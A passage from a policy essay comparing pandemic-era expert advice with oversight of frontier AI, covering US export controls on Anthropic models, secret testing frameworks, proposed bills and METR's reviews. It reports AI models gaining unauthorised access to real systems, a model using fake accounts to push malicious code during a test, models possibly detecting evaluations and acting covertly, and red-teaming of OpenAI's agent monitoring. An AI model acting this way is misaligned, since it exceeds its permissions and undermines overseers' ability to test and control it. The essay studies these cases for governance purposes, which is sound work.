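The order does not mention NAIAC, PCAST or CAISI. CAISI could still contribute, because it is part of NIST, whose director the officials had to consult. The order also lets officials share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might see evidence that the government's own advisory committee does not.

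The 30 days were a compromise. A May draft would have allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The government published no technical advice with the order, so outsiders could not tell whether the people who would do the testing thought 30 days was enough.

### Two models withdrawn, and a third delayed

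Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable, but in practice everyone lost access. The models became available again on 1 July.

The classified threshold was not due until August, so the officials could not have relied on it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the decision followed no formal testing process or agreed limit. The apparent trigger was a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. If so, the key technical evidence came from a company that has invested in Anthropic and also develops competing models. Amazon may have been right about the flaw, and reporting it may have been responsible. But governments should have someone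 without a stake check such reports, and there is no public record that anyone checked this one.

The legal basis was uncertain too. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argued that the export rules fit poorly, partly because it is hard to treat a model's future answers as exports when they do not yet exist. The Biden administration had planned a rule specifically to control model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

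On 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and said it was limiting the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. This account comes from the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI said it had told the government who the partners were, while Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the government had vetted them.

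The public therefore learned about the request through the company and about the approval through a news site. If government experts found something dangerous in GPT-5.6 in June, and something reassuring by July, the public could not examine either finding.

### The framework that nobody may read

The voluntary framework was ready by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute relies on American companies for early access to their models.

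The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the records on 7 August and then sued. In September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). That month the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but the government still declined to produce the key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

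The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. Officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all under exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. One of the records was the framework itself, a seven-page Word document dated 31 July.

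The executive order does not require this much secrecy. It calls for a classified process to measure hacking abilities, but does not call for the framework to be classified. A published list of test questions could help an attacker, or help a developer train a model to pass. Seven pages on how a company takes part might contain some sensitive details, but probably not on every page. Officials could have published the rules and kept the threshold secret.

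### Is this a reasonable way to decide?

Speed is a good argument for the American arrangement. Mythos appeared in April, and within about two months the government had issued an order and restricted the model. A council of part-time professors might have needed longer just to agree on the question. CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* explains that the order aims to give defenders a head start to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models. That requires quick decisions and some secrecy. CFR doubts the head start will be enough, because finding flaws is often easier than getting everyone to install the fixes.

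The arrangement also creates a government source of evidence. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that any workable system of mandatory review would need a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities, and that the order starts to build one. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that developers have good reasons to raise alarms but also profit from advertising how powerful their models are. The government should therefore be able to measure models itself.

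Supporters can also say that elected politicians are clearly in charge. Unlike British ministers in 2020, Trump has not claimed to be "following the science", and he has no panel of experts to blame. But voters can judge a decision only if they know what it was and roughly why the government made it. Members of Congress are not much better informed than voters, and several senators had to write to the administration to ask about the framework.

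The need to act quickly also cannot explain why the evidence was still secret months later. Even SAGE's minutes from the start of the first British lockdown were public within about ten weeks. By November, the models that the US government had restricted in June had been back on the market for four months.

The critics disagree about what the government should do instead. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a licensing system in all but name. He concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But this administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether a decision was made for safety or as punishment. He also imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election,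 but not the Democrats. He has no evidence that this happened, but nobody could check if the rules were secret.

The James Madison Institute comes from the opposite political side but similarly fears that any control point over AI will become a political tool for whoever is in power. It prefers that companies keep sharing models voluntarily with CAISI. A contributor quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* objects on practical grounds that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so the people building the models may not be allowed to know the rules for releasing them.

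Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects to having the NSA, an intelligence agency, judge the models. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government, so it is a sensible choice for questions about hacking, but it is poorly suited to explaining its findings to the public or judging what happens to hospitals and businesses when a model they depend on suddenly becomes unavailable.

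A small independent panel with security clearances could have answered much of this criticism without causing delay. It could have reviewed the evidence after 12 June and said publicly whether that evidence supported the decision, without revealing how the jailbreak worked. The public would still have had to trust the panel, but its members would not have worked for Amazon or for the officials who made the decision.

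### What Congress has proposed

Congress once considered a temporary body much closer to an expert council. In June 2023, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, Ken Buck, a Republican, and other members of the House introduced the National AI Commission Act. It would have created a 20-person commission to recommend how to regulate AI. Each party would have chosen ten members from computer science, industry, labour, government and civil society. This would have stopped a president from picking only allies, though the members might have split along party lines. The bill never became law. In September 2023, the Senate instead invited the heads of more than a dozen AI companies to the first in a series of forums, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The Landscape of US AI Legislation*.

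By 2026 the main proposals were for regulators. On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four co-sponsors. It went from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* considered very fast for Congress. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of campaign groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards and compulsory audits independent of the companies. Senators from both parties were working on their own bill, but Hashim and Irwin thought in October that a deal was a long way off (*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

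In early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revised version) | Proposed in the House | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposed in the Senate | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
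| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside AI companies |

Any of them would give the government a firmer legal basis than it had in June. Evaluators inside the companies would also see much more than Britain's AI Security Institute can. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which strengthens the case for an executive order in the meantime.

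None of the three bills is built around a council of independent advisers. The "Independent Evaluation" in FRONTIER's full name refers to examining companies' models. The government would still need advisers who can also tell it that its own policy is wrong, because all three bills put the new regulator in the department that imposed the controls of 12 June, under a secretary whom the president can dismiss.

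## How far AI resembles a pandemic for the purposes of expert advice

The American officials who restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 were in much the same position as British ministers in March 2020. They had to decide within days, few people could see the evidence, and waiting for better evidence might have made things worse. This is the main reason to look to the pandemic's advisory bodies when designing one for AI. The two cases are less alike in what advisers have to work with, and on some points AI is closer to mad cow disease than to COVID-19.

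| | COVID-19 | BSE before 1996 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What anyone could count | Daily cases, hospital patients and deaths | Sick cattle, but not infected ones that looked healthy | Test scores, and incidents that somebody notices and reports |
| Who held the facts | Mostly public bodies | Government vets and the meat trade | Mostly the developers |
| Where most experts worked | Universities and public institutes | Universities and public institutes | Companies, to a large extent |
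| What a government controlled | Schools, shops, borders | Feed and slaughter | Use at home, but seldom development |
| End | About two years | Many years | None in sight |

### What anyone can count

Doctors certify deaths and hospitals know how many patients they have, so new COVID-19 figures were available every day. The figures were poor at first but improved, and they could settle an argument quickly, as Irish ministers found within two weeks of rejecting a lockdown in October 2020.

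Reasonable measures of AI's capabilities exist, such as the British AI Security Institute's estimates of the length of the security tasks a model can complete by itself, but measures of its harms are much worse. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports, recorded 233 incidents in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. That was 56 per cent more than the year before, and the rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more journalists covering it.

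Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 were discovered only because companies searched their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what models did during tests). The search found three cases in which models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, but it had missed some transcripts. In August, while assembling material for outside reviewers, the company found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

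That was a very large search, and Anthropic disclosed its own mistake. But the fourth case had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and the public still depends on the company to decide where to look.

Unlike a virus, an AI model may also recognise a test and behave differently. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used these tactics on a real developer during a British government test. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have noticed they were being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and may be better at acting covertly.

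Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of a model's behaviour, but a model may score well only because training taught it to do well on those tests. An AI council asked about this risk would be in roughly the same position as the Southwood working party in 1988, when no test could detect BSE in a cow that looked healthy.

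### What outside reviewers could conclude

Hospitals, laboratories and public health agencies supplied most of the data that SAGE's modellers used, whereas an AI council would have to get much of its evidence from companies. Governments can produce some evidence themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the British institute reported the Mythos 5 incident from its own testing. But the institute needs a company's consent to test an unreleased model.

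Cotra works for METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, though she wrote in her own name. METR's reviews in the autumn of 2026 show what outsiders can learn with different amounts of access.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had the least evidence to work with, because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low as of July. The reviewers thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards were good. They also thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and did neither.

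Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks at OpenAI testing the system that monitors AI agents inside the company. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe having access to the company's code and internal documents and interviewing about a dozen staff. They found new weaknesses and estimated how much of the agents' activity the system could cover. The estimate was a wide range, with a low end of about three quarters, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

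Rein and Kaufman could therefore find faults that a reader of company documents would probably have missed. But their findings apply to the system as it was on 21 July, and the public account did not appear until 22 October. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses in its working safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes. The exercise also focused on what agents could do in principle, so it provides little evidence of what they were likely to do.

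METR got extensive access to Anthropic's private data to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what was missing. Even with access to the evidence, researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

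The companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A minister would want to know about that disagreement but would find it hard to judge without the redacted evidence.

So the reviewers with the most access had to ask readers to trust them, while nothing was redacted for those who saw least. A council with similar access would probably face the same choice between access and openness. SAGE's early minutes were also secret, but the government published them about four months after the group's first meeting on the virus. By contrast, there is no obvious date when a company's research methods stop being valuable to competitors.

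Companies sometimes redact less. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR could say that, apart from exceptions it noted, they had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Review can also improve a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

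### Who the experts work for

Most of SAGE's participants were academics. Stanford's AI Index reports that about 71 per cent of people who completed an AI PhD in the United States and Canada in 2022 took jobs in industry, and 20 per cent went into academia. In 2011 the two shares were almost equal, at about 41 per cent each. The Index also found that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable new AI models in 2024.

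Many academics have financial ties as well. For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. Such funding does not prove that a professor's advice is biased, and medical experts have financial ties too, as the dispute over America's vaccine committee showed. But unlike many AI systems, the coronavirus did not belong to a company, so virologists could study it without working for one.

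Evaluators may also be close to the companies in other ways. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for financial auditors, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's own standard, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

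METR's reviews were critical enough to cast doubt on the charge of leniency. It also disclosed its ties itself, whereas it was the press that reported UN panel members' links to AI donors. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could stop inviting it, but hospital trusts had to keep reporting deaths whatever they thought of SAGE.

### How far the experts agree

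AI researchers disagree more about the size of the danger than scientists did early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Scientists argued about masks, schools and lockdowns in 2020, but by late March few disputed that the virus was spreading fast and would kill a great many people if nobody changed their behaviour.

In the autumn of 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading AI venues. It received 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15 per cent. Depending on how the question was worded, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5 or 10 per cent, and between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more.

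Wording mattered even more for timing. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. When the question asked about fully automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates ought to be fairly close, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

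A low response rate adds to the doubt, because people with strong opinions about AI may be more likely to answer. A smaller survey of 475 people, published by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2025, found that 76 per cent thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. Both surveys came before the advances and incidents of 2026, and the same people might answer differently now.

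The 2023 respondents agreed more about other harms. More than half thought that false information, authoritarian control of populations and worsening inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. A council might agree more easily on advice about these harms, although they raise social questions of the kind that the Dutch Societal Impact Team struggled to answer quickly.

### No end date and limited reach

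SAGE stood down once the emergency was over. An AI council would have no equivalent end point, and its findings would keep going out of date. METR's November review, for example, covered the models that Anthropic had in mid-July.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want developers to publish how long each new generation of AI took to build and how long an independent team took to review it. They are concerned about "review debt", which builds up when a company trains or releases its next system before anyone has dealt with the important questions about the last one. They accept that the two numbers do not measure safety, since the length of a review does not show how good it was.

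The location of AI developers also limits what national advisers can achieve. In 2020 a government could close its own schools and shops, but most governments have little say over how companies develop frontier models, because those companies are in other countries. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, users elsewhere also lost access, regardless of their own governments' views.

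Most countries have to deal with AI developed abroad, just as nearly all had to deal with a coronavirus that came from abroad. Governments worked to limit the virus's effects at home, and they can do the same with AI by deciding what their hospitals, schools and police may use. But those decisions would not stop a criminal from attacking a Dutch hospital with a foreign model that the hospital never bought, and nobody can recall a model's weights once its developer has published them.

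### What the comparison gets right

The pandemic is most useful as a guide to making decisions before the evidence is complete. Infections in March 2020 were doubling within days, while the length of the security tasks that AI can complete takes months to double. Even at this slower rate, waiting for obvious harm puts governments at a disadvantage. Early warnings are also easy to misread. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

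The analogy is limited even here, because AI experts have no ratio for estimating the harm a model will do from its test score. Epidemiologists could estimate how many deaths would follow from a given number of infections, so they could calculate at least roughly how many more people would die if action were delayed by a week.

COVID-19 restrictions affected nearly every part of society, and AI is reaching courts, hospitals, schools and workplaces at once. In both cases, specialists in the immediate threat know only part of what ministers need to know. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, governments may again have to gather advice from many fields quickly.

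Pandemic rules depended on public trust because they worked only if millions of people followed them, while rules on frontier models mainly need a few companies to comply. Trust still matters for AI because without it, patients may refuse treatment that uses AI, and voters may not support costly limits on a danger they cannot see.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Bartoš and colleagues (*Nature*, 2022) found that about 90 per cent of Czech doctors trusted the vaccines, while many members of the public thought only half did. Telling people the true figure raised vaccination by about 4 percentage points, and the effect lasted for months. An AI council could publicise expert agreement in the same way only where it exists, and experts disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

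Petersen and colleagues tested different descriptions of a vaccine on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes in 2021. Openness about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust. Trust also fell after ministers told the public that British beef was safe. A council that is frank about uncertainty may therefore make a policy less popular in the short run.

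Neither experiment compared independent experts with experts who worked for government, so the evidence that independence itself raises trust is indirect. People who are worried about AI may also doubt that a council of AI specialists shares their concerns, because specialists tend to be more optimistic than the public. In surveys that the Pew Research Center published in 2025, 56 per cent of American AI experts and 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years.

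### A proposal modelled on Sweden's Lagrådet

When experts cannot agree on how dangerous a model is, they can still ask who is responsible for it. In October 2026 Rosenbacke and colleagues proposed a small independent body to put such questions to AI laboratories. One of its precedents is Lagrådet, Sweden's Council on Legislation, which dates from 1909. Its senior judges examine proposed laws before parliament votes and say publicly whether they are legally sound, but they cannot block them. In 2018 they advised against a bill that gave some young asylum seekers a new chance to stay in Sweden for their studies. Parliament passed it anyway, but its members could read the judges' objections before voting.

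The new body would ask each laboratory three things:

- Who inside it can stop a system, and who answers for letting one go ahead?
- Who outside it checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

A satisfactory answer would need a named person, a date and a number that someone else could measure. It would also have to describe a power to stop the system, one that someone had already used or independently tested, or admit that nobody had done either. The body would publish the answers, its judgement of each, and a list of who had not replied.

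The body would have five to seven members serving three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove a member. No laboratory or investment fund under examination would have a seat. Laboratories and investors would pay into a common fund, each providing no more than 20 per cent, so the body would need at least five contributors. It would dissolve if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years.

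The proposal avoids the problem of measurement, because the body would not have to know how dangerous a model is to see that a company has not said who can switch it off. For the same reason, a good answer would be weak evidence that the model is safe. A company could name the right person and test its controls every month, yet still misjudge what its model could do. The body would not inspect models, so it could not correct that mistake.

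It would also lack an audience like that of Lagrådet, whose judges write for a Swedish parliament that is about to vote, under a procedure in the constitution. A laboratory could ignore the questions, and no vote would follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that investors, customers and governments will refuse to deal with companies that do not answer. If these groups keep dealing with them, the first company to reply will put itself at a disadvantage and gain nothing, which is one reason the proposal treats legislation as a later step.

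Three of the four people behind the proposal work on tools for this kind of decision review, and they declare that interest. One of the four, Martin McKee, was a member of Independent SAGE, which also had no power except to speak publicly.
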